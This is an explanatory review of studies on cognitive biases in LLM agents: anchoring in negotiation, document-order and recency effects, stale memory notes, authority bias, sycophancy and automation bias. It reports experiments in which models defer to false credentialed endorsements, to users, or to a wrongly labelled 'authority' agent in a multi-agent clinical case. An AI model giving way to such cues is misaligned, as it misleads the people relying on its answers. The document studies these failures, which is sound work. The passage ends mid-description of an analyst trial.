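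Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks*, studied agents with something real to divide up. In their simulation, two agents negotiate over 60 MHz of radio bandwidth and 40 GHz of processing capacity. One represents a broadband service and the other a service that can't tolerate delay. Each makes an opening proposal, and they have up to five rounds to agree. The team describes an anchored agent as one that acts as if it were maximising

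U(a) − γ × d(a, a₀)

where U(a) is the usefulness of allocation a, d is its distance from the opening proposal a₀, and γ is the strength of the anchor. An agent with γ = 0 would ignore where it started.

Over 200 trials, one study compared opening proposals from a fixed, conservative rule with proposals drawn at random from a distribution. The agents ran on a small model with about a billion parameters. Random openings raised energy savings to as much as 25%. Average delay was also higher with random openings, but both methods kept delays within the limits.

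The experiment shows that the opening proposal affects the result, but not that the agents gave it too much weight. The fixed proposal was informative because it came from a calculation of current demand. The random proposals were also lower, with most likely values 2% and 10% below the estimated optimum for the two services, while the fixed rule aimed about 5% above it. Lower openings would save energy even if the agents simply accepted the first workable deal. The negotiation procedure also forms each proposal by adjusting the last one and stops at the first acceptable agreement, so the result would depend on the starting point with almost any model. To isolate the model's contribution, one could hold demand fixed, start the agents from two arbitrary proposals, and compute the anchoring index from the allocations they settle on.

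### The order of search results

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, ran a much cleaner test, using documents instead of numbers. A program generated small fictional worlds so models could not rely on memorised facts. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Of the 20 documents in that world, three support Ines Ashdown (the designated right answer), two support Maren Morrow, and 15 support neither. The documents are typically 17 or 18 words long.

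The agent has two tools. A search returns up to three titles, each with a nine-word snippet, and a reader opens one document in full. The agent can make three calls in total before it has to answer, so after one search it can open at most two documents.

The first page of results always contains one document that supports the right candidate, one that supports the wrong candidate and one that is neutral. In half the runs, the document supporting the wrong candidate comes first and the one supporting the right candidate comes second. In the other half, these two swap places and nothing else on the page changes. The neutral document is always third, so the swap can't detect an advantage for the last position. Xiao and Yu also used this harness to test planted hypotheses and records of dead-end searches.

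An anchoring index can't be computed for names because they have no numerical distance between them. Xiao and Yu instead took the percentage of runs in which the agent adopted the wrong candidate when it came first and subtracted the percentage when it came second. The result is 0 if order has no effect and 100 points if it always decides the answer. They ran 10 models on 200 worlds in each order.

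| Model | Effect of order when searching (points) | Effect of order with all evidence supplied (points) | Searching runs that ended without a choice | Wrong answers after opening the right document, when the wrong one came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | +66.0 | +0.5 | 21% | 66% of 181 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +45.5 | 0.0 | 8% | 69% of 193 |
| Qwen3-Next | +34.5 | +7.5 | 53% | 22% of 159 |
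| GPT-5.6 Luna | +33.0 | −1.0 | 41% | 41% of 198 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +26.0 | 0.0 | 3% | 0% of 58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +21.3 | +0.5 | 64% | 12% of 175 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +16.5 | 0.0 | 67% | 16% of 190 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +15.0 | 0.0 | 14% | 34% of 165 |
| Claude Fable 5 | +9.6 (unreliable) | 0.0 | 27% | 34% of 106 |
| GLM-5 | +7.6 | 0.0 | 89% | 4% of 192 |

Xiao and Yu detected an effect in nine of the ten models, from 7.6 points in GLM-5 to 66 in MiniMax M2.5. Fable 5 returned so many empty responses that its true effect could be from −8.5 to +28.5 points.

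Whether an agent gives the same answer in both document orders is a fairer test than whether its answer is correct. The first page has one document on each side and little reason to prefer either. In the Stellenbrook world, the wrong document is the symposium's bulletin and the right one is a set of recollections, so a careful reader might well trust the wrong one. But the page contains the same documents in both orders, so the order should not change the answer.

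Even so, the percentages measure how often order decides the answer, not how much weight the agent gives to position. An agent that considers the top result very slightly more likely to be right, as it often is with real search engines, would choose it every time the evidence was otherwise tied, producing an effect close to 100 points. The better response to a tie would be to report that the sources conflict or to search again, because the collection as a whole favours the right candidate by three documents to two.

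### Two routes to the wrong answer

The trajectories show that models fail at different stages. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the right one in only 58 of 200 runs. It never adopted the wrong candidate in those 58 runs, but did so in 43% of the other 142, so it failed mostly because it gathered too little evidence. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 66% of them, which suggests that it mainly weighed the evidence poorly. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved in much the same way.

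Opus 5 and MiniMax would need different remedies. Telling Opus 5 to read both sides before answering might well help, but MiniMax usually opened the right document already.

These figures are only descriptive, because the agents chose which documents to open, and the runs in which Opus 5 opened the right one may have differed in other ways. Agents could also see part of a document without opening it. The snippet for the right document in the Stellenbrook world ends with the director's first name, Ines, which may be how Opus 5 avoided the wrong answer in more than half of the runs in which it never opened that document.

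The scoring also adds a small error. It counts a run as adopting the wrong candidate if an LLM judge marks the answer incorrect and the answer contains that candidate's full name. Xiao and Yu found some answers that met both conditions but favoured someone else, for example by giving only the right candidate's first name. Removing the ones they found lowered Opus 5's effect from 26 to 23 points.

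### When the agent has all the evidence

Xiao and Yu also gave the models all five relevant documents in the prompt, with no tools, and varied which one came first. The effect of order almost disappeared. Only Qwen3-Next showed an effect, of 7.5 points. For the other nine models, an equivalence test showed that the effect was within 5 points of zero.

Xiao and Yu do not conclude that searching causes the bias, because supplying the evidence creates a different task. When the evidence is in the prompt, the models read full texts instead of snippets, don't have to open documents, and see the documents after the first in a new random order each time. The prompt also contains three documents for the right answer and two for the wrong one, while the first page of search results contains one of each.

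The outcome measure may also hide an effect of document order. When they had all the evidence, GLM-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna almost never adopted the wrong candidate in either order, so order could barely change the number of wrong answers. It could still affect how often they declined to answer. Luna answered correctly in 125 of 200 runs when a document supporting the wrong candidate came first, and in 141 when one supporting the right candidate did. GLM-5's figures were 60 and 73. These differences may be due to chance, but a count of wrong answers would miss them even if they were real.

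Declined answers matter even more in the search runs, where they count as not adopting the wrong candidate. In a logged Stellenbrook run, Haiku 4.5 opened both documents, reported that one named Morrow and the other Ashdown, and did not choose between them. That is a reasonable answer, but it lowers the measured effect. GLM-5 had the smallest effect, but it declined to choose in 89% of its runs. Of 198 runs in each order, it made a choice in only 17 when the wrong document came first and in 27 when the right one did. Its effect of 7.6 points is a difference of 15 runs, so it must have chosen the wrong candidate in at least 15 of those 17 runs and at most 2 of the 27. When GLM-5 did choose, then, it nearly always chose the candidate in the first document. The numbers are small and the runs in which it chose may be unusual, but its small effect is probably due to caution rather than indifference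 to order.

The size of the effect also depends on the surrounding software. In an early version of the harness, an agent could exceed the three-call limit by sending several calls in one turn, and Opus 5's effect was 7 points. A second version checked every call against the limit, but its two conditions often had different documents on the first page, and the effect was 36 points. In the final version, it was 26 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's effect in the three versions was 23, 28 and 45.5 points. Every model's estimate was positive in all three versions, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but the ranking of models by effect size could easily change with another search tool or a higher call limit.

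## Recency bias and other effects of order and date

Xiao and Yu's search agents favoured the first document on the page. Recency bias is the preference for whatever comes last in the context or has the newest date. The last item in a trajectory is often also the newest, because fresh data tend to arrive late, so when an agent keeps favouring its last tool return, the log alone isn't enough to tell whether position or date matters. Reordering the context may fix a position effect, but it won't help if the agent trusts a document because of the date printed on it.

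### Separating position from date

Suppose two equally reliable news stories, A and B, give different headcounts for a company. To separate the effects of order and date, a tester can run the same question in four versions, pairing each order of the stories with each assignment of the two dates. The invented figures below are the share of runs in which the agent adopts story A's headcount.

| | A has the newer date | A has the older date |
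|---|---|---|
| A stands last | 80% | 40% |
| A stands first | 70% | 30% |

Moving A from first to last adds 10 percentage points in either column, which is the position effect. Giving A the newer date adds 40 points in either row, which is the date effect. A tester who compared only the top-left and bottom-right cells would find a difference of 50 points and could not tell how much of it came from position and how much from date. If the position effect were 30 points in one column and zero in the other, the cues would interact, and the average effect of 15 points would not match the agent's behavior in either column.

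Changing the date on a story may create a contradiction with other clues to its age, such as a mention of "last week's earnings call", that affects the model's answer. The cleanest test uses texts with no other clues to their date.

### How fast old observations should fade

A simple model of recency gives each observation a weight that falls exponentially with its age:

weight = e^(−λ × age) / (sum of e^(−λ × age) over all observations)

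The latest observation has age 0, the one before it has age 1, and so on. When λ is 0, every observation counts equally. With ten observations and λ = 0.5, the weights sum to about 2.52 before normalization, so the latest observation gets 1/2.52, or about 40%, of the total weight, compared with 10% under equal weighting. The next two get 24% and 15%, and the oldest gets 0.4%.

Suppose an agent monitors a server whose response time was 100 milliseconds in the first nine readings and 150 in the tenth. Weighting the readings equally gives an estimate of 105 milliseconds, and λ = 0.5 gives about 120. Which estimate is better depends on whether the server has changed.

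If the true response time is stable and the readings are noisy, putting heavy weight on the latest reading wastes data. With λ = 0.5, ten readings yield an estimate about as precise as a plain average of four. "Bias" here means misplaced weight, since the estimate isn't consistently too high or too low.

If the response time drifts, old readings describe a server that no longer exists, and discounting them is correct. Chergui and colleagues write the same model as a running update:

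new estimate = α × new observation + (1 − α) × old estimate

They point out that this matches a simple Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to an α of about 0.39, which is best for a randomly drifting quantity when the typical drift between readings is about half the typical measurement error. If the drift is slower, the best λ is smaller. The same agent could therefore have a recency bias on one server and good judgement on another.

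The running update can also cause the opposite bias, primacy, which gives too much weight to early information. With α = 0.05, the starting estimate still has 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of the weight after ten new observations. Chergui and colleagues recommend keeping several estimates with different decay rates, and adapting quickly only when a statistical test signals a real change.

A tester can't look up λ for an LLM, but can estimate the weights by changing one observation at a time and recording how far the agent's answer moves. Age in the formula may mean an item's distance from the end of the context or the time since its date, so the test must also vary position and date separately.

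### When people favour the first item or the last

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, from *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), is the best-known account of when people show primacy or recency. It treats a belief as a number between 0 and 1 that moves with each item of evidence. In a simple version, supporting evidence raises the belief by a fraction of its distance from 1, and opposing evidence lowers it by a fraction of its current value, so the same opposing evidence lowers a strong belief more than a weak one.

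People who revise a belief step by step end up closer to the last item of evidence. For example, a person might start with a belief of 0.5 and see two items of equal strength, 0.6, one for and one against. If the supporting item comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and then falls to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.32. In the other order, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.68. Under Bayes' rule, the two items cancel out, so the belief should end at 0.5 in either order.

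By contrast, people who give one judgement at the end should, according to the model, start from the first item and adjust once for everything after it, which favours the first item. When the evidence is complex, they have to work through it piece by piece, and recency returns. In a long series, people also respond less and less to new items, which pushes towards primacy.

Xiao and Yu's agents favoured the first document on the page, even though they opened documents one at a time. Reading tool returns one after another resembles the step-by-step case, where one might expect recency. The comparison is loose, since nobody asked those agents for a judgement after each document, and a language model can consult its whole context each time it writes. Still, it wouldn't be safe to assume that an agent will show recency because a person would.

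### The middle of a long context

Research on position effects in LLMs long centred on a pattern called "lost in the middle". Liu and colleagues, in a 2023 preprint published in 2024, found that models answered questions well when the relevant document was near the start or end of the context and worse when it was in the middle. This pattern combines primacy and recency effects. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that answers to questions that need several documents were best when the relevant passages were at the end and worst when they were in the middle.

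The U-shape may come partly from the architecture. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, showed that it is present in untrained models. Each token, or word fragment, can draw only on earlier ones, so the first tokens influence everything after them by many routes. The last token has a direct path to the output, and tokens in between have neither advantage. Training can weaken the pattern. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that the model Hunyuan-A13B became better at retrieving text from the middle as it trained on more long documents.

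Newer models have improved at using material in the middle of a long context, but unevenly. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text, and ran 50 problems per condition. When the other text was problems with worked solutions, the older MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end but only 8% of those in the middle. Three of four newer models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1) scored within 4 percentage points of their end-position accuracy when the problem was in the middle. The fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 32 points lower in the middle than at the end.

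When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models did worse if the target problem was in the middle, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and length. Even at 8,000 tokens, MiMo-V2.5-Pro fell from 100% to 44%. At that length, repeating the problem at the end brought all nine models tested back to within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem was placed at the end.

These drops may have more to do with how a model chooses which question to answer than with how it weighs evidence. When a prompt contains many unanswered problems, the model could answer any of them, and the last one is a natural choice. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers in the middle condition matched the answer to some other problem in the text, compared with 22% in the end condition. An agent with the same fault would respond to the latest message or tool return and neglect the original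 task. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that directly, because the user's task is usually at the start of an agent's context and they placed nothing there.

In *Lost in the Evidence?*, Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026) repeated earlier experiments with current models and found that a small set of topics can hide or exaggerate the effect of document order. Results also varied with the model and the quality of the search engine, so a position effect measured with one known relevant document may not hold for real search results.

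### Artificial dates on search results

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested how dates affect LLMs used as rerankers, which put a search engine's results in a better order. Seven models from 2023 and 2024 first ranked 100 passages for each of 129 queries. The team then added a false publication date to every passage and had the models rank the list again. The passage in last place was dated 1 January 2025, the one above it 2024, and so on back to 1926 for the top passage.

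After the second ranking, the top ten were newer by 0.8 to 4.8 years on average. Measuring the shift in years can make the preference for new material look stronger than it is, because consecutive ranks were dated exactly one year apart. If the dates had been one month apart, the same reshuffle would have produced a shift of less than five months. A complete reversal of the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer.

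The design also guarantees that any shift in the top ten is toward newer dates. That group started with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that moved up into it made it newer, whatever the reason. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the top group began with the lowest possible average year, and they put more weight on ranks 11 to 20, which could have become older but became newer in every model. That is better evidence, although a control list with the same date on every passage would have shown how much reshuffling happens without date differences.

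The second experiment used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. Each model picked one passage from a pair, then chose again after the researchers dated its choice 1980 and the other passage 2025. Qwen2.5-72B reversed its choice in 9% of pairs, Qwen2.5-7B in 12%, Llama-3-70B in 21% and Llama-3-8B in 25%. The order stayed fixed, so position can't explain the reversals. Some of these pairs may still have been near-ties, where any added text would have changed the choice. A further run that gave the newer date to the preferred passage would show how many.

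Even a clean date effect wouldn't show whether the preference is a mistake. The newer of two equally relevant passages is usually the better choice if they are about tax rules, but the date should matter much less if they explain photosynthesis. In the exponential model, the right λ likewise depends on how fast the subject changes.

### Outdated notes in an agent's memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferred airline, and these go out of date. *The Memory Trust Gap* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) varied the date and position of such notes independently. In one of its 150 scenarios, a calendar entry puts a meeting in Room B and a stored note puts it in Room A. The note was dated earlier or later than the calendar entry and came first or last. The study also varied whether the note had a label and how official its source looked, and tested all 16 combinations of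 these four factors.

They measured how often the model acted on the outdated note. A positive number in the table means that the newer date or the last position made the model do so more often.

| Model | Newer date (points) | Last position (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +26 | −22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +15 | +1 (not significant) |
| Qwen3-4B | +52 | +14 |
| Qwen3-8B | +56 | +11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +6 | 0 (not significant) |
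| Llama-3.2-3B | +53 | +12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +41 | +25 |

Date had a larger effect than position in every model. The smallest Qwen model favoured newer dates but earlier positions (date recency with positional primacy), which a single "recency bias" score would have hidden. The reversal of the position effect with model size may be specific to Qwen, since the smallest Llama model showed no clear position effect.

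Reliance on the note jumped as soon as its date was one day newer than the calendar entry's, and a larger gap added little, so the date effect didn't follow the exponential model. The LLMs apparently treated "newer" as a yes-or-no property. The jump disappeared when the note kept its label, so the date mattered most when nothing else identified the text as an old note.

Larger models read the dates more accurately and followed them more. Qwen3-8B never acted on a plain outdated note but always acted on the most misleading version, while the 0.6B model's rate rose from 19% to 63%. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, and it does lead to the wrong room. But the misleading date was false, and a later note might well record a change of room that the calendar missed. Whether the models relied on dates too much depends on how often a newer note is right, and in this experiment it never was.

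Giving a model better information seems to help more than giving it a rule. Labeling each item with its source and date raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41% to 95%, and removing the outdated item beforehand raised it to 100%. An instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made results worse.

In other tests, models give too little weight to new information. *STALE* (Chao, Bai et al., 2026) tested whether models notice when a later fact invalidates an earlier memory without explicitly contradicting it. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. Models sometimes recognised that a memory was outdated when asked directly, but still failed to act on the change. They did worst on questions that assumed the outdated fact was still true. Models may therefore give too much weight to explicit dates and too little to changes they have to infer, though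 the two studies used different models and tasks.

### What is known about running agents

There is much less evidence on recency in full agents than in single prompts. Hu and Ramachandran supplied the calendar entry as fixed text, and none of their models had more than 8 billion parameters. An agent with a working calendar tool could check the entry again or ask the user, which may be the best response to conflicting dates. Zhang and colleagues also used fixed prompts, and Fang and colleagues' rerankers didn't choose what to read.

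Chergui and colleagues ran agents in a simulated phone network. The agents shared a memory that discounted old records and emphasized past failures. Compared with agents that had no memory, they had about a fifth of the delay and roughly 40% higher energy savings. That comparison shows the value of the memory as a whole. Isolating the effect of recency would require a second group of agents with the same records but no discount for age.

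A more direct test could intercept tool results during a run. If an agent requests two documents at once, the software can deliver them in either order, or swap their dates, and let the agent continue. The tester could then see whether the order or dates affect only the agent's next step or also its final answer, including in runs where the agent goes back to check.

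## Authority bias towards high-status sources

Authority bias is the extra weight an agent gives a source because of its status, beyond what the source's accuracy warrants. A research agent that believes a company's audited filing over an anonymous post is using status sensibly, because audited filings are right more often than anonymous posts. It would show authority bias if it believed a famous analyst over an obscure one with an equally good record.

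### How much weight a source deserves

Chergui and colleagues model trust as a weighted average:

final estimate = τ × source's estimate + (1 − τ) × agent's own estimate

Authority bias can be described as a high trust weight τ, on a scale from 0 to 1, that persists when the source conflicts with local evidence. For example, τ is close to 1 when a network controller accepts a vendor's performance reports without checking its own counters.

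A high τ can still be correct. If the two estimates have independent errors and neither runs systematically high or low, the most accurate weighted average weights each one by the inverse of its error variance. The correct τ is then 0.8 for a source whose typical error is half the agent's, and 0.5 for a source that is only as accurate as the agent, however prestigious it is.

Chergui and colleagues recommend basing trust on each source's track record. Their update rule gives better performers exponentially more weight, and a sensitivity setting controls how much more. If two sources are right 90% and 70% of the time, the better one gets 55% of the weight at a sensitivity of 1 and 88% at a sensitivity of 10. They also suggest hiding vendor names while the agent compares sources. This prevents authority bias, but the agent also loses any information the name gives about accuracy.

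### Crossing truth with the label

A tester can separate useful deference from bias by giving an agent true and false claims, each presented once with an attribution to an expert and once without. The figures below are invented.

| | No label | Expert label | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 85% | 90% | +5 |
| False claims accepted | 25% | 45% | +20 |
| Gap between true and false | 60 points | 45 points | −15 |

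The full table shows that the label makes the agent accept more claims, both true and false, and narrows the gap between their acceptance rates. A tester who used only true claims would conclude that the label helps, and one who used only false claims would conclude that it does harm.

Part of that shrinkage occurs because the agent already accepted most true claims, so that rate had little room to rise. The label multiplies the odds of accepting a false claim by about 2.5 and the odds of accepting a true one by about 1.6. If it had multiplied both by 2.5, the agent would have accepted 93% of true claims, and the gap would still have fallen to 48 points. Most of the shrinkage therefore looks like a general willingness to believe experts. Only about three points of it suggest that the agent has become worse at telling true from false.

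Whether that willingness is a bias depends on how often experts are right. If half of experts' claims are true, the label lowers the agent's accuracy from 80% to 72.5%. If 90% are true, the label raises it from 84% to 86.5%. The label doesn't change its accuracy when experts are right 80% of the time.

### Experiments with expert labels

Early work on authority bias in LLMs often studied models that grade answers. In 2024, Guiming Chen and colleagues found that fake references could sway these models' judgments. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) found that models were more likely to cite documents labelled as human-written, even when an LLM had written them. Newer experiments vary the source's status in steps.

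Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, a one-line endorsement from one of four people backed either the right answer or a wrong one. This is the truth-by-label design with four labels. The table gives the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, the model answered 54.3% correctly.

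| Endorser | Accuracy after a correct endorsement | Accuracy after a wrong endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

A physician's correct endorsement raised accuracy about as much as a wrong one lowered it. Surprisingly, in the first row, a correct endorsement from a first-year student lowered accuracy more than a wrong one did. Two Gemma models also lost accuracy after a first-year student's correct endorsement and gained slightly after a wrong one. These models may treat a junior person's opinion as evidence against an answer, which would be a status effect in the opposite direction from the physician's.

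Following the physician is less clearly a mistake. If a physician gets 90% of such four-option questions right, with errors independent of the model's, then by Bayes' rule the physician's answer is more than 7 times as likely to be correct as the model's. Half of the physician's endorsements in the experiment were wrong, but the model had no way to detect this. The drop to 18.7% therefore shows how much damage a false credentialed endorsement can do, but not that the model gives real physicians' answers too much weight.

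Comparisons with a no-endorsement baseline can also mislead. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 25.7% on MedQA with no endorsement, about what guessing would produce. A wrong endorsement from a first-year student raised its accuracy by 22 points. Wrong advice is unlikely to have improved the model's medical knowledge, so the extra line of text probably changed how it responded to the format. Comparisons between endorsers avoid this problem because every prompt includes an endorsement line.

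Mammen and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible to authority bias as other models. However, they took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters, without having it write anything first, so their result is weak evidence of how susceptible these models are when they reason before answering.

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) attributed identical opinions, which were uninformative on average, to human experts, friends or other LLMs. Expert opinions changed the models' answers most, whether the opinions were right or wrong, and larger unanimous groups had more influence. When a human and an LLM disagreed, models that changed their answer tended to side with the human if the prompt called the human an expert, and with the LLM if it called the human a friend, so expertise evidently mattered more than being human. The trust that models report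 may also differ from how they act. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but tended to delegate predictions to the algorithms.

### Sycophancy and instruction priority

An agent may also accept a claim because of sycophancy or instruction priority, both of which can look like authority bias. Sycophancy is deference to the user, whatever the user's status. Instruction priority is the order in which developers deliberately train models to obey messages when instructions conflict. It doesn't determine which factual claims are true, so an agent can correctly ignore a web page's command to abandon its task and still believe a false statement on the same page.

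*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) compared how wrong answers attributed to sources and to users affected eight models. Each model answered trivia questions with no cue, with a note that a "verified source" gave a particular wrong answer, and with a statement from a user who claimed to be a domain expert and was "pretty sure" of the same wrong answer. The table shows how much each cue raised the rate of wrong answers in five of the models.

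| Model | Verified source (points) | User claiming expertise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

Grok and GPT-5.4 followed the source but barely responded to the user, so a sycophancy test would have missed their authority bias. The gap between the two effects was smaller in the other three models. In Qwen3.5, for example, the user's effect was 85% as large as the source's. Neither cue affected Gemini-3.1-Pro.

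The two cues differ in certainty as well as speaker, since "verified" sounds more certain than "pretty sure". This matters because in all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion from a source changed the fewest answers and a verified one the most. Kumar and Chopra therefore also tested three models with the same quoted claim, changing only the description of the speaker. The source still had more influence than the user, by 20 points in Qwen3.5, 34 in OLMo-3.1 and 50 in GPT-OSS. But this version described the source as a "verified expert" and the user only as the user, so status and role changed together. To separate them, a tester would need four speakers: an expert user, an ordinary user, an expert third party and an ordinary third party.

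Models' internal activity provides better evidence that deference to sources differs from deference to users. Kumar and Chopra estimated the pattern of activity that accompanies a source's endorsement and the pattern that accompanies a user's, then removed one or the other while the model answered. In Qwen3.5, removing the source pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with wrong sources by 11 points and with wrong users by 42. The separation was weaker in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user pattern did. The two patterns are very similar, so the two kinds of deference probably share some mechanisms.

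A related intervention reduced Qwen3.5's agreement with wrong sources on trivia from 43% to 5%, but Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the model still accepted correct information from sources afterwards. A model that ignored every source would also do well on this measure, so a remedy needs to be tested with both correct and incorrect sources, the two rows of the truth-by-label table.

### Senior agents in a group

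Instruction priority is hardest to rule out as an explanation in multi-agent systems. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a clinical case in which one agent had already proposed a treatment plan that followed medical guidelines. When the system labelled another agent as an authority, an auditor and a summariser adopted that agent's wrong plan in all ten runs, whereas they chose the right plan in all ten runs without the label.

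The paper calls this failure deterministic, but ten failures in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate of about 70%, and all the runs concern a single case. The paper also describes the system as configured to privilege the authority. If that configuration told the other agents to defer, they were following instructions, and whoever wrote the prompts is at fault.

One prompt in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tells the agents only that a colleague "has been deemed the relative expert on this topic". Deference under this prompt could be authority bias. Another prompt states that the expert's first answer is known to be correct, and tells the others to use it by default and switch away from it only as a last resort. An agent that defers under that prompt is following instructions and relying on what it has been told about the expert's accuracy. A fair test of the label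 would give the agents no rule about deference and no guarantee that the expert is right.

### Status scores without a matching control

Some authority tests don't isolate deference to the source. *CoBRA* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2025), a toolkit for setting the strength of biases in simulated people, includes two authority tests. The first, named after Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, combines 15 statements with five authorities and scores the agent's agreement from 0 (full disagreement) to 4 (full agreement). Every prompt names an authority, so the score can't separate deference from agreement with the statement itself. An agent that already thinks cryptocurrencies are a scam would score high on the statement that they are, whoever made it. Subtracting the score for the same statements with no source would isolate the authority's effect.

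The second test, named after the Stanford prison experiment, makes the agent a guard, teacher or manager whose subordinates resist. Agents that demand strict compliance score high. The test measures how an agent uses its own power, which could easily be unrelated to how it treats an expert's claim. Liu and colleagues expect the two scores to rise together and use each to check the other, but a mismatch wouldn't necessarily mean either test was faulty.

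In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one person. When the four candidates differed only in academic rank, GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more than 90% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually chose the PhD candidate for papers and datasets, but chose the tenured professor in 73% of decisions about the CV. Higher rank therefore gave candidates no consistent advantage. List order also affected the results. Models chose an undergraduate 355 times, and the undergraduate was listed first in 353 of those cases.

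In a second comparison, one requester came from the Global North and the other from the Global South. The Global South includes most poorer countries but also rich ones such as Qatar. The three large models chose the Southern requester 75% to 87% of the time. When AlDahoul and colleagues adjusted for national income, that preference mostly disappeared, and GPT-4o leaned towards the North. The two small models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured the North even at equal incomes.

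Nobody in these scenarios makes a claim that the model could believe or doubt, so the results aren't evidence of authority bias. They do show that a label can stand for something the tester didn't intend. "Global South" mostly stood for low income in the large models, and "professor" could similarly suggest expertise, a reputation to protect or less need of help. A tester who wants to isolate expertise could keep the title fixed and vary only the person's stated record of accuracy.

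### What a test on a running agent would add

Kumar and Chopra also placed the false endorsement in text formatted as a retrieved document. Removing the source pattern again reduced agreement with the endorsement, by roughly 20 to 31 points. However, no agent had searched for the document or could check it. Kumar and Chopra propose an experiment in a working tool environment that would change the attribution of a tool's claim while keeping the claim fixed, and separately change whether the claim is correct.

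The trajectory would then show what the agent did before it accepted the claim. An expert's name might make it skip a second source, or it might accept the claim provisionally and check it later. A search agent also sees names on the results page before it reads any claims. If it opens only the results from famous institutions, status has affected which evidence it gathers.

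## Automation bias towards tools and other AI systems

Automation bias is accepting output because a tool or AI system produced it, without the checking that its error rate calls for. Researchers first described it in people who work with automated aids. They distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. For example, a doctor makes an error of commission by prescribing an unsuitable drug that the software recommended, and an error of omission by overlooking a dangerous drug combination because no warning appeared.

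*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) notes in its review of this research that people can also rely on an aid too little, often after it has raised many false alarms. Reliance should therefore be proportional to the aid's accuracy, and blanket trust and blanket distrust fail this standard equally badly.

Experiments can easily produce errors of commission. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say "I don't know". People who saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI gave that answer much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

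The evidence on omission is less direct. The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional readers of mammograms worked with and without cancer-detection software. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it, perhaps because they searched less carefully where it marked nothing. But six readers is a small group, and if the study ranked skill by unaided results, some of the drop would have occurred by chance.

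### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (27 October 2026) reports a randomised trial testing whether experts still make the important decisions when an agent does the work. Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand it.

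Before making a final recommendation, the analysts in Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) had to make four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity as yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost, and they could compare farms by adjusting for differences in level or by comparing changes over time. A coin flip determined which option each analyst's agent would favour, and another determined which final recommendation it would favour. The agent had to make the best honest case for its assigned option. The analysts didn't know about the flips.

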